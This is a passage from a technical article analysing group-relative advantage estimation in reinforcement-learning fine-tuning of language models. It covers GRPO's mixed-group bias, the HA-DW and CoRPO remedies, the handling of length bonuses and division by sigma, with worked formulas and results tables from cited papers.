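Unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, and the remaining mixed groups are not a representative sample. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang and colleagues (not the team behind *Save Your Saturated Data*) argue that mixed groups give a biased estimate of how hard a question is, so training gives too little weight to correct answers on hard questions. Their calculation is right, but for mean-centred advantages it doesn't follow that the model learns too little from hard questions.

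### The group mean among mixed groups

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the trainer samples groups of eight. About 43% of the groups contain no correct answer and have a mean of 0. Nearly all the others are mixed, because eight correct answers almost never occur together. The mean over all groups has to be 0.1, so the mixed groups must average $0.1/0.57\approx0.176$. In general,

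$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

In mixed groups, the mean reward $\mu$ is on average above the success rate $p$ when $p$ is below 50%, and below it when $p$ is above 50%. An answer's estimated advantage is $r_i-\mu$ and its exact advantage is $r_i-p$, so the error is $p-\mu$. Yang and colleagues prove that, among mixed groups, this error is negative on average for hard questions and positive for easy ones. At a 10% success rate, it averages −0.076 for groups of eight and −0.023 for groups of sixteen.

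The success rate in an individual mixed group is also often higher than the true rate. For groups of eight, the chance of this is 78%, averaged over true rates from 0 to 25%.

A corollary is that correct answers to hard questions get too small an advantage, and wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty. The table shows this for groups of eight when advantages are not divided by σ. The last column also includes answers in unanimous groups, whose advantage is zero.

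| Success rate | Answer | Exact advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | correct | +0.9 | +0.7875 | +0.7875 |
| 10% | wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.0875 |
| 90% | correct | +0.1 | +0.168 | +0.0875 |
| 90% | wrong | −0.9 | −0.7875 | −0.7875 |

### A constant factor of seven eighths

Every entry in the last column is exactly 7/8 of the exact advantage. This is the factor $(G-1)/G$ that separates mean-centring from RLOO.

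Take the correct answer at a 10% success rate. The other seven answers contain 0.7 correct ones on average, so the group mean is $1.7/8=0.2125$ and the advantage is 0.7875. The general formula for a correct answer in a mixed group is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\text{correct, mixed}]=\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}$$

The denominator $1-p^{G-1}$ is the chance that at least one of the other answers is wrong, which makes the group mixed. When $p$ is 10%, this chance is practically 1, so restricting to mixed groups changes almost nothing, and almost all of the shortfall comes from the factor 7/8. The same holds for wrong answers to easy questions, so both errors that the corollary emphasizes come from this constant factor.

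Correct answers to questions of medium difficulty lose about as much as correct answers to hard ones. At a 50% success rate, they average 0.441 in mixed groups, which is 88% of the exact value of 0.5. Hard questions are therefore at no real disadvantage, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the loss for both.

Counting only mixed groups does matter for a correct answer to an easy question. At a 90% success rate, the other seven answers are all correct 48% of the time, and the group then produces no update. In the remaining 52% of cases, the advantage averages 0.168, well above the exact value of 0.1. Including the groups with no update lowers the average to 0.0875, so the overestimate in mixed groups offsets those groups except for the usual factor of 7/8.

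Whether the constant factor counts as a bias is a matter of wording. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the estimator biased because of it, while *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) calls Dr. GRPO practically equivalent to RLOO.

### What mixed groups contribute to the update

Even in mixed groups alone, the model does not learn too little from hard questions. At a 10% success rate, 17.6% of the answers in mixed groups are correct, compared with 10% overall. This higher share more than makes up for the correct answers' smaller advantages. The average update from a mixed group is 1.54 times the question's exact policy gradient, compared with 0.88 times for a question with a 50% success rate. If a trainer resampled each question until its group was mixed, the hard question would get too much weight, as the previous section showed.

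Comparing answers in pairs shows why the zeros belong in the average. The mean-centred update equals

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\times\text{the average over all pairs of}\ \tfrac12(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

where $s_i$ is again the score of answer $i$. Each pair on its own gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, provided that we count pairs with equal rewards as zero. A unanimous group is simply a group in which every pair is of this kind. Statisticians call an average over pairs a U-statistic, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the theory of U-statistics to show that, as groups grow, the method performs as well as one that knows the true success rate.

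The main drawback of a small group is noise, though the added noise can be modest. For the one-parameter question used earlier, with a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, estimating the baseline rather than knowing it exactly raises the variance of the update by about 4% (after correcting for the constant factor). The increase matters more near 50%, where an exact baseline would remove the noise completely. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* also treats group size as a question of noise, and its method chooses the size that minimizes the gradient's mean squared error for a fixed total number of answers.

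### When the factor is not constant

Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the factor $(G-1)/G$ only if every group is the same size. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trains models to write GPU programs over several rounds of feedback and compares attempts separately at each round. If some attempts end early, later rounds have smaller groups. With the ordinary group mean, the factor would be 15/16 for a round with sixteen attempts and 3/4 for a later round with four, so the later round would get too little weight. *Dr. Kernel* removes the factor by using leave-one-out baselines.

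Dividing by σ also makes the shortfall depend on the question's success rate. At a 10% success rate, a correct answer's exact advantage divided by the exact standard deviation is 3, but its average normalized advantage over mixed groups of eight is 2.09, or 70% of that. At a 50% success rate, the average is 94% of the exact value. Yang and colleagues prove that correct answers get too small a normalized advantage at every success rate below 50%, and conclude that dividing by σ does not remove the error.

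But these exact values apply to GRPO with very large groups. The shortfall only means that small groups reduce the extra weight GRPO gives to hard questions. A trainer who wants the highest average success rate has no reason to restore that weight.

Han and Hu identify a different kind of bias. Training systems often generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Trainers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, usually with a limit on the ratio. The limit means the weighted scores no longer average to zero, so subtracting a baseline can change the average update. They show that using the group mean as the baseline then generally introduces bias unless the trainer also centres the scores. This bias can arise whether or not any groups are unanimous.

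### From "inherently biased" to a conditional claim

The first version of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, from January 2026, called the group-relative advantage "inherently biased", although its theorem applied only to mixed groups. The revision of November 2026 states this condition in the abstract. Yang and colleagues also weakened their claim about graded rewards. They first wrote that the estimate is always too low for hard questions and too high for easy ones, but they now say the direction of the error depends on the distribution of rewards. The abstract still describes correcting the error as critical for robust and efficient training.

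The theorem is also hard to apply because it describes groups from a question with a known success rate, but a trainer sees only the group and has to estimate the rate. To check the effect on real data, Yang and colleagues selected 50 questions from each of two datasets on which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct answer in eight, and another 50 from each on which it had given exactly one wrong answer. They then sampled 128 answers to each question.

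Only 72 of the 200 selected questions had fewer than 16 rare answers among the 128, or less than 1/8. So for most of the questions, the group of eight did not exaggerate how common the rare answer was. This does not contradict the theorem, because selecting questions by their group result is different from fixing their success rate. But it means a single success in eight is not good evidence that the success rate is below 1/8.

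### Reweighting by a running difficulty anchor

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy on recent batches, called the difficulty anchor. In the simplest version, $C$ is the average accuracy over the last $h$ batches. A question counts as hard if its group mean is below $C$ and as easy if it is above. Each advantage is then multiplied by

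$$\Phi_i=\lambda\,e^{D_iM},\qquad M=|\mu-C|$$

The sign $D_i$ is $+1$ for correct answers to hard questions and wrong answers to easy ones, and $-1$ for the other two combinations. The constant $\lambda$ scales all advantages equally, and $\lambda = 1.3$ gave the best average result.

Suppose the anchor is 0.5 and one answer in a group of eight is correct. Then $M=0.375$, the correct answer's GRPO advantage rises from 2.65 to 5.00, and each wrong answer's advantage changes from −0.38 to −0.34. If seven of the eight are correct, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −5.00 and each correct answer gets +0.34.

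Yang and colleagues trained models on 7,500 problems from MATH with groups of eight. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Test set | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.4 ± 0.3 | 77.9 ± 0.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.0 ± 0.6 | 20.4 ± 0.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.4 ± 0.3 | 63.6 ± 0.4 |
| Minerva | 33.7 ± 0.4 | 36.8 ± 0.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.4 ± 0.4 | 44.9 ± 0.2 |

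All five gains are statistically significant. HA-DW also makes answers somewhat longer, so it could benefit from using more compute. When both methods had the same budget of 120 million generated tokens, HA-DW averaged 48.0% and GRPO 46.5%, so the extra tokens explain at most part of the gain.

The method also helped outside mathematics. The next table gives average scores on IFEval (following instructions), GPQA (science questions) and API-Bank (using tools). GSPO is a GRPO variant that clips the probability ratio of whole answers instead of single tokens.

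| Base method | 4B model | 4B with HA-DW | 8B model | 8B with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.2 | 41.8 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| GSPO | 40.0 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| DAPO | 40.3 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 50.6 |

Of the 18 individual comparisons behind these averages, HA-DW won 15.

### Corrected error or extra weight

HA-DW works in these experiments, but probably not because it corrects an estimation error. The error in the theorem depends only on the success rate and the group size, while HA-DW's multiplier also depends on the anchor. The method therefore treats a question with a 60% success rate as easy when the model averages 40% and as hard when the model averages 80%, although the estimation error is the same in both cases.

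HA-DW's multipliers are also the wrong size. Yang and colleagues derive the factor that would make the baseline correct on average among mixed groups. For a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time, in a group with one correct answer out of eight, this exact correction multiplies the correct answer's mean-centred advantage by 1.06 and each wrong answer's by 0.57. HA-DW with an anchor of 0.5 multiplies them by 1.89 and 0.89.

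Larger groups offer a more direct test. Going from eight answers to sixteen removes about 70% of the theorem's error at a 10% success rate. If that error were what limited GRPO's accuracy, the larger group should have produced much of HA-DW's gain. Average accuracy on the five mathematics sets rose only from 46.5% to 47.0% with sixteen answers, while HA-DW reached 48.7% with eight.

The change in difficulty weights is a better explanation. With an anchor of 0.5 and groups of eight, HA-DW raises the weight of a question with a 10% success rate, relative to one at 50%, from 1.25 under GRPO to about 1.62. By symmetry, the increase is the same at 90%, because wrong answers supply most of the update for an easy question and HA-DW strengthens their penalties. HA-DW therefore gives easy questions more weight overall, even though it rewards their correct answers less and is meant to reduce "unnecessary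 exploitation" of them.

The other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Reweighting only the hard questions raised the average to 48.2%, which is most of the full gain. On MATH500, the improvement came from the two hardest of the five levels, where HA-DW led by 3.4 points. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some hard training questions, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6, as expected of a method that relies more on those questions. Fixed anchors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gave averages of 48.1%, 47.8% and 48.0%, so the exact boundary between hard and easy mattered little. The theorem's boundary of 0.5 did slightly worse than the other two.

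Part of the gain may not depend on difficulty. HA-DW averaged 47.4% with $\lambda=1$, so more than half of its lead over GRPO appeared only when $\lambda$ rose to 1.3. This change multiplies every advantage by the same number, and it is unclear why it helped so much, since the optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a constant multiplier on the gradient. Running plain GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of the improvement comes from scale alone.

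## Rewarding the least bad answer when every answer fails

With binary rewards, if every answer in a group fails, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. With graded rewards, failed answers can have different scores, and training favours the highest-scoring ones because any answer above the group mean gets a positive advantage, however low that mean is.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, logged such a case while training Qwen3-8B as a verifier, a model that judges other models' answers. The verifier saw two solutions to a programming problem, one correct and one wrong, and rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depended on the gap between the ratings:

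| Rating of the correct solution minus rating of the wrong one | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4, or any other output | −2 |

In the logged case, the verifier rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong solution 1. This mistaken judgement earned a reward of −1, but the group mean was −1.125, so it got an advantage of +0.125 and training made it more likely. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean. GRPO gives such a group the same advantages as a group with seven correct answers and one wrong answer.

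In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage.

### The argument against the group mean

The case that Garg and colleagues make against GRPO has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training should never reinforce a failed answer.
2. GRPO reinforces failed answers when the rest of the group did worse.
3. GRPO's baseline is therefore at fault.

The second premise is simple arithmetic, but the first is doubtful, even though Garg and colleagues limit it to tasks where correctness is objective and the reward is poorly calibrated. Even if both hold, the problem could be the reward rather than the baseline.

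Subtracting a constant baseline does not alter the expected update, as shown earlier, so the sign of one answer's advantage says little about where training is heading. Within a group, the baseline also cancels from every comparison:

$$A_i-A_j=r_i-r_j$$

If a mild failure scores 1 point more than a bad one, its advantage is 1 point higher under any shared baseline. (Dividing by σ rescales this gap, which the next section takes up.)

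Suppose a question has three kinds of answer, each with its own parameter. The model gives a correct answer 1% of the time (reward 1), a near miss 60% of the time (reward −1) and a hopeless answer 39% of the time (reward −2). The average reward is −1.37. The exact policy gradient for each parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and this average:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient |
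|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 1 | +0.024 |
| Near miss | 60% | −1 | +0.222 |
| Hopeless | 39% | −2 | −0.246 |

Near misses become more likely even if the baseline is fixed at 0 and every sampled near miss gets a negative advantage. Hopeless answers are pushed down twice as hard, and much of the probability they lose goes to the near misses. Forbidding positive advantages for failures therefore does not prevent some failures from becoming more likely.

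One drawback in the example is that the near misses gain so much that the probability of a correct answer falls slightly at first, even though its parameter rises. This drop follows from the rewards and the current probabilities, and changing the baseline would not prevent it on average. The near misses stop gaining once the average reward rises above −1, which happens when hopeless answers are less than twice as common as correct ones.

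### When partial credit is worth following

Preferring the less bad answer is useful if partial credit measures progress. A program that passes six of ten tests may be closer to working than one that passes two, and a model that never writes a working program can learn only from such differences in partial credit.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit. The penalty was added because about 10% of the answers in early experiments were abnormally long and repetitive. If six of eight answers are wrong and the other two exceed the limit, the mean is −0.25 and each wrong answer that finished gets +0.25. This breaks the first premise, but it teaches the model to finish, which it has to do before it can be right.

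The verifier's reward also seems to rank failures sensibly. Suppose the verifier favours the correct solution with probability $q$. The average reward is $0.5q-(1-q)$ for a small rating gap and $q-2(1-q)$ for a large one, so a large gap is better only if $q$ is above 2/3. The verifier therefore does best by expressing strong confidence only when it is likely to be right. A reward of −1 instead of −2 then usually marks a less overconfident mistake, which there is good reason to prefer.

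If partial credit does not measure progress, the reward itself needs fixing. For example, a program might pass several tests by always returning the same value. Raising the baseline would still give that program a higher score than a real attempt at the problem that passes fewer tests.

Noise in the reward is a related problem. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that independent random errors in a judge's scores most often flip the sign of an advantage when the answer is close to the group mean. For groups of eight and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign is wrong about 39% of the time if the true gap from the mean is 0.125, as in the logged case, and about 3% of the time if it is 0.875. A fixed threshold of 0 would make the sign much more reliable for a true reward of −1, but comparisons between two failures would still be noisy.

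### The CoRPO threshold

The remedy that Garg and colleagues propose, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), stops the baseline from falling below a correctness threshold $c$:

$$b=\max(c,\mu),\qquad A_i=r_i-b$$

For the verifier, $c=0$. If the group mean is negative, every failure gets a negative advantage, −1 in the logged case. If the mean is positive, CoRPO is the same as mean-centring, and even an acceptable answer gets a negative advantage if its reward is below the mean. Garg and colleagues intend the model to learn to be correct first and then to improve the quality of its answers.

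They also want the threshold to reduce inflated advantages. A group mean from a few samples is below the true average about half the time, which raises every advantage in the group. To measure this, they sampled 128 answers to each of 80 training tasks and repeatedly drew groups of eight. CoRPO eliminated the inflation on medium and hard tasks. On hard tasks, however, its baseline was always above the true average, so it consistently underestimated advantages, whereas the group mean's errors average out over groups.

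The threshold has little effect on the expected update. An answer's reward affects the baseline only through the group mean, so in a group of $G$ answers, raising that reward by 1 raises the baseline by at most $1/G$. With groups of eight, two answers whose rewards differ by 1 therefore have average advantages that differ by between 7/8 and 1, so the model learns from the same ranking of answers with almost the same spacing.

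The training recipe discards groups in which all rewards are equal. This is harmless under GRPO, but under CoRPO a group of eight rewards of −1 would have given eight advantages of −1, so discarding it removes part of the push against a common failure. Suppose 90% of answers to a question earn −1 and the rest earn −2. Without the filter, CoRPO follows the exact policy gradient, which already makes the milder failure more common. With the filter, the average update in that direction is about 1.48 times as large as the exact gradient, compared with 0.875 times for mean-centring. On such a question, CoRPO as tested therefore reinforces the milder failure more strongly than mean-centring, the rule it is meant to correct.

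### The verifier experiments

Garg and colleagues trained separate verifiers on 4,890 programming examples and 3,507 mathematics examples. They sampled eight answers per programming example and sixteen per mathematics example. Both sets of runs used one update per batch, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. They tested each verifier on 196 programming and 157 mathematics examples, with 16 attempts at each. In the table, mean@16 is the average accuracy over those attempts, in percent.

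| Training data | Test data | Measure | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | mean@16 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Programming | Programming | pass@16 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Programming | Mathematics | mean@16 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Programming | Mathematics | pass@16 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | mean@16 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | pass@16 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
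| Mathematics | Programming | mean@16 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | Programming | pass@16 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

Verifiers trained with CoRPO did worse on the kind of problem they trained on and better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalization, but the evidence is weak, and the scores have no error bars. The programming-trained verifier's 1.3-point lead in pass@16 on mathematics amounts to about two examples. The mathematics-trained verifier's results on programming are practically tied overall, with a gain on medium problems (67.2% against 62.5% in mean@16) and small losses on easy and hard ones.

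In the same study, turning off weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step, raised CoRPO's out-of-domain mean@16 from 53% to 55% after 200 steps, a larger change than the difference between GRPO and CoRPO. Moving from a ten-point rating scale to the four-point one had a much larger effect, raising CoRPO's in-domain mean@16 from 37% to 56%. Garg and colleagues suggest that the finer scale rewarded tiny amounts of partial credit. This is some evidence that, when failures mislead training, the reward is the first thing to fix.

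### What pushing down every answer does

When all sampled answers have negative advantages, training shifts probability from each of them to answers the trainer did not sample. These may include correct answers but also other kinds of failures, and the update contains no example of what the model should do instead.

A baseline of 0 also makes the update noisier. In the group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2, the squared advantages sum to 11 with a baseline of 0 and 0.875 with mean-centring. If the gradients of different answers are unrelated and equally long, as assumed earlier, the baseline of 0 gives the update about 12.6 times the variance for nearly the same expected signal.

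Even so, a high baseline can be useful for reasons other than variance. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared baselines on a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They added 0.5 to the lowest-variance baseline or subtracted 0.5 from it, which gives both versions the same variance. With the lower baseline, training tended to reinforce whatever action the policy had just tried, and some runs settled on the second-best action. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also discusses whether discouraging the policy from committing to an action too early matters more than reducing variance.

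These results support the intuition behind CoRPO, but they are not strong evidence against the group mean. When Chung and colleagues used the policy's average reward as the baseline, which the group mean estimates, those runs also converged to the best action. Their proofs of failure are for natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps after unlikely actions than ordinary policy gradient does.

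Decugis and colleagues class CoRPO among the rules that can weight successes and failures unequally. Their experiments with language models, described earlier, suggest that emphasizing failures helps early in training and hurts later.

CoRPO's runs do not show that late decline. On hard programming examples, its pass@16 rose from 75.6% halfway through training to 80.9% at the end, while GRPO's fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. Early in training, CoRPO's positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the loss as its negative ones, and the ratio rose as more groups passed the threshold. Because the threshold puts less emphasis on failures as the model improves, it may avoid the problem that a constant emphasis creates.

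Baselines matter more when the trainer reuses answers from an older version of the model. If the trainer does not correct for the difference between the old and current models, lowering the baseline pulls the current model toward the old one, and raising it pushes the current model away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the effect of lowering the baseline.

Meta's AsymRE method moves the baseline in the opposite direction to CoRPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that AsymRE sets the baseline below the group mean to favour learning from good answers. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), it does this because another policy's failures are not particularly worth learning from.

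GRPO corrects for old answers through its probability ratio, but clipping limits this correction differently for positive and negative advantages. Neither the correction nor the clipping explains the verifier results, because Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch.

### Bonuses that decide the ranking

Many trainers add smaller rewards for brevity or correct formatting to the reward for correctness. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in these bonuses. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *EFRame* that a wrong answer can then get a positive advantage just for being short. When every answer is correct, the longest get negative advantages for the same reason. Wang and colleagues regard both as misleading and use binary rewards where they can.

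A brevity bonus is meant to favor shorter answers when all the answers in a group are correct, but when all are wrong, it may teach the model to give up early on hard questions. The group mean doesn't distort anything in either case, because a reward that favors brevity regardless of correctness already scores a short wrong answer above a long wrong one.

Filtering can remove these all-incorrect groups if it checks correctness. A filter that only removes groups with equal total rewards would miss them, since the bonuses make the totals differ. *APR* (2026), which penalizes redundant reasoning, uses DAPO's rule of keeping only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. This rule also discards all-correct groups, where a model can most safely learn to be brief.

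### Correct answers with negative advantages

Bonuses can also give a correct answer a negative advantage in a group that contains wrong ones. Suppose correctness is worth $w$ and $k$ of $G$ answers are correct. A correct answer falls below the group mean if its bonus is below the group's average bonus by more than

$$w\left(1-\frac kG\right)$$

With $w=1$ and groups of eight, the bonus has to fall short by 0.875 if one answer is correct but by only 0.125 if seven are, so the problem arises most easily on questions the model usually gets right.

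In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that write Lean proofs. They state that at least one correct proof has a negative advantage exactly when the average reward of all the correct proofs is below the group mean. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a single long proof can fall below the mean while the other correct proofs stay well above it.

In their experiments, a correct proof earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, and separate bonus terms based on repetition and length each ranged from −1 to 1 with equal weight. A short wrong proof could therefore outscore a long, repetitive correct one, and changing the baseline could not fix this.

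Their equal-right advantage takes its sign from correctness and its size from the bonuses. It rescales the bonuses within a group to a number $S_i$ between 0 and 1, then assigns

$$A_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{if the proof is correct}\\-(1-S_i) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the group's success rate is above a set level, the method uses the ordinary GRPO advantage. The table compares the rules on an 8-billion-parameter prover, with results averaged over ten runs. MiniF2F, MathOlympiadBench and PutnamBench are sets of formal mathematics problems, listed here from easiest to hardest.

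| Reward and advantage | MiniF2F solved | MathOlympiadBench solved, of 360 | PutnamBench solved, of 644 | Tokens per proof, MathOlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, GRPO | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 28,693 |
| Reward with bonuses, GRPO | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 14,906 |
| Reward with bonuses, equal-right | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 15,632 |

On MathOlympiadBench, the equal-right advantage gave most of the reduction in length without the loss in accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the advantage's sign, because Yan and colleagues used the best training mix for each method, which had 30% hard problems for the equal-right run and 20% for the GRPO runs. The new rule also provides a training signal when every proof in a group fails, which binary GRPO does not.

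### Comparing the remedies

A common recommendation is to pay the bonus only for correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives one such reward, due to Arora and Zanette:

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\,\big(1-\alpha f\big)$$

Here $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the answer's length relative to other correct answers. If $\alpha$ is below 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Wrong answers all score 0, so length no longer matters when every answer fails. (*GDPO* (2026), which the next section discusses, also tests a length reward that depends on correctness.)

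Correct answers can still receive negative advantages. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *DRPO* with three correct and three wrong answers. After the length penalty, the correct answers score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the group mean is 0.255. The answer scoring 0.2 is below the mean, so its normalized advantage falls from +1 without the penalty to −0.17. The paper's remedy extends DisCO by giving shorter correct answers more weight, and it never gives a correct answer negative weight.

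Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace the harm to wrong answers lowering the baseline for length. If correct answers earn $1-\gamma L_i$ and wrong ones earn 0, where $L_i$ is an answer's length, the mean-centred advantage of a correct answer can be rearranged as

$$A_i=\left(1-\frac kG\right)(1-\gamma\bar L)-\gamma(L_i-\bar L)$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length of the correct answers. The second term compares correct answers with one another and is not distorted. The first shows the damage, which is that being correct is now worth $1-\gamma\bar L$ instead of 1. The penalty weakens the reward for correctness most on questions that need long answers. Measuring length relative to $\bar L$ would remove this effect without changing the baseline.

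Peng and colleagues calculate separate advantages for accuracy and length, compare length only among correct answers, and scale the length term by the fraction of correct answers. They tested this on two 1.5-billion-parameter models and four mathematics sets:

| Rule | R1-Distill: accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no length penalty | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
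| GRPO, linear penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| Separate advantages | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

The separate advantages saved nearly as many tokens as the linear penalty, with little or no loss in accuracy. Part of the difference may come from σ, since the linear penalty ran with GRPO and the new method with RLOO.

The next table shows how the main rules treat the two disputed cases. It leaves out KL penalties and entropy bonuses.

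| Rule | Every answer wrong | Can a correct answer get a negative advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | No update | No |
| Bonus for every answer | Bonuses rank the failures | Yes |
| Bonus for correct answers only | No update | Yes |
| Separate length advantage | No update | Yes, mostly on easy questions |
| Equal-right advantage | Pushes failures down, least for those with the best bonuses | Only above the set success rate |
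| CoRPO | Pushes all failures down, the worst ones hardest | Yes, once the group mean passes the threshold |

Binary rewards are the safest choice if correctness is all that matters, but they score an answer with a slip in the last line the same as a hopeless attempt. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this difference without partial credit. The method gives the model its own failed answer, prompts it for a new solution, and scores that solution as right or wrong. A near miss is easier to correct, so it leads to more successes than a hopeless attempt. The method also replays some successful answers and penalizes the model for making them wrong.

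With Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics sets to 64.4%, compared with 59.8% for GRPO with eight answers per question. GRPO reached 61.1% with sixteen answers, the same number the new method generates, so extra sampling accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain.

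## Small reward differences turned into large updates

Graded rewards can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but they can also give two equally good answers slightly different scores. Mean-centring keeps the resulting gap in advantage as small as the gap in reward. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which is just as small, so the model gets a full-sized update.

### Why the scale of the rewards drops out

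As noted earlier, multiplying every reward in a group by a positive constant $a$ leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Adding a constant $b$ makes no difference either:

$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, a reward model might score seven answers at 0.70 and one at 0.71. The mean is 0.70125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the advantages are +2.65 for the best answer and −0.38 for the others. A group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones gets the same advantages. Mean-centring alone would give the near-tied group advantages of +0.00875 and −0.00125, a hundredth of those for the group with one correct answer.

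Binary rewards cannot produce such a near tie. In a mixed group, σ is at least $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, which is slightly less than $1/\sqrt G$. For groups of eight the minimum is 0.331, so dividing by σ multiplies the centred rewards by between 2 and 3.02, compared with 302 in the near-tied group. With binary rewards, the only effect is the modest change in difficulty weights described earlier.

The advantages cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, but they do not shrink as they should when the answers are almost equally good.

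### What ε prevents

The small constant ε in GRPO's denominator halves the advantages when σ equals ε. If seven of eight answers get the same reward and one gets a different reward, σ equals ε when the gap is about 3ε, which is 0.000003 with verl's ε of $10^{-6}$. For the gap of 0.01 above, verl's ε lowers the advantages by 0.03%, and an ε of $10^{-4}$ lowers them by 2.9%.

ε prevents division by zero, and a large enough ε also suppresses rounding errors, but a smaller one may not suppress them. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) mentions $10^{-8}$ as an example. Rewards stored as 32-bit numbers can differ by as little as 0.00000006 near 0.7. If one answer in a group of eight scored higher than the rest by that amount, it would still get an advantage of about +1.8 with an ε of $10^{-8}$.

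The protection ε provides also depends on the reward scale. If a judge scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the same ε is a hundred times smaller relative to the spread in rewards.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Most graded rewards contain some error. Suppose that for half the questions in a batch, the answers differ in quality and their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. For the other half, the answers are equally good, and scoring errors alone give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.01. With mean-centring, the squared advantages in the second half are on average 1/400 of those in the first. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes them equal. If the gradients of different answers are unrelated and equally long, as assumed earlier, half the noise in GRPO's update comes from questions where the rewards differ only by scoring error.

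Dividing by σ never changes the sign of an advantage. A noisy judge ranks near-equal answers in the wrong order just as often under mean-centring alone, but under GRPO those mistakes produce updates as large as those from correct judgements on clear cases.

Random errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, so their updates average to zero over many groups, though they make training slower and less stable. Systematic errors don't cancel this way. If a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, every near-tied group pushes the model being trained toward longer answers.

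This gets worse as the answers become more alike. Let $\tau$ be the spread of real quality within a group and $s$ the spread of unrelated scoring errors. In a large group, the two parts of GRPO's advantages have typical sizes

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\quad\text{(quality)},\qquad\frac{s}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}\quad\text{(error)}$$

Under GRPO, the error part rises from about 0.1 when real differences are ten times the errors to 0.995 when they are a tenth of the errors. Under mean-centring, the error part stays at $s$ and, unlike under GRPO, the whole update shrinks as the answers converge.

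Answers do seem to converge in practice. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on writing and instruction-following tasks with a reward that combined specific criteria, an overall quality score and automatic checks of explicit constraints. They gradually removed the overall score because answers to the same prompt grew closer in overall quality, which made the score less informative.

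Their rule also omits the division by σ, to avoid unstable rescaling when rewards hardly vary:

$$A_i=6\,(r_i-\mu)$$

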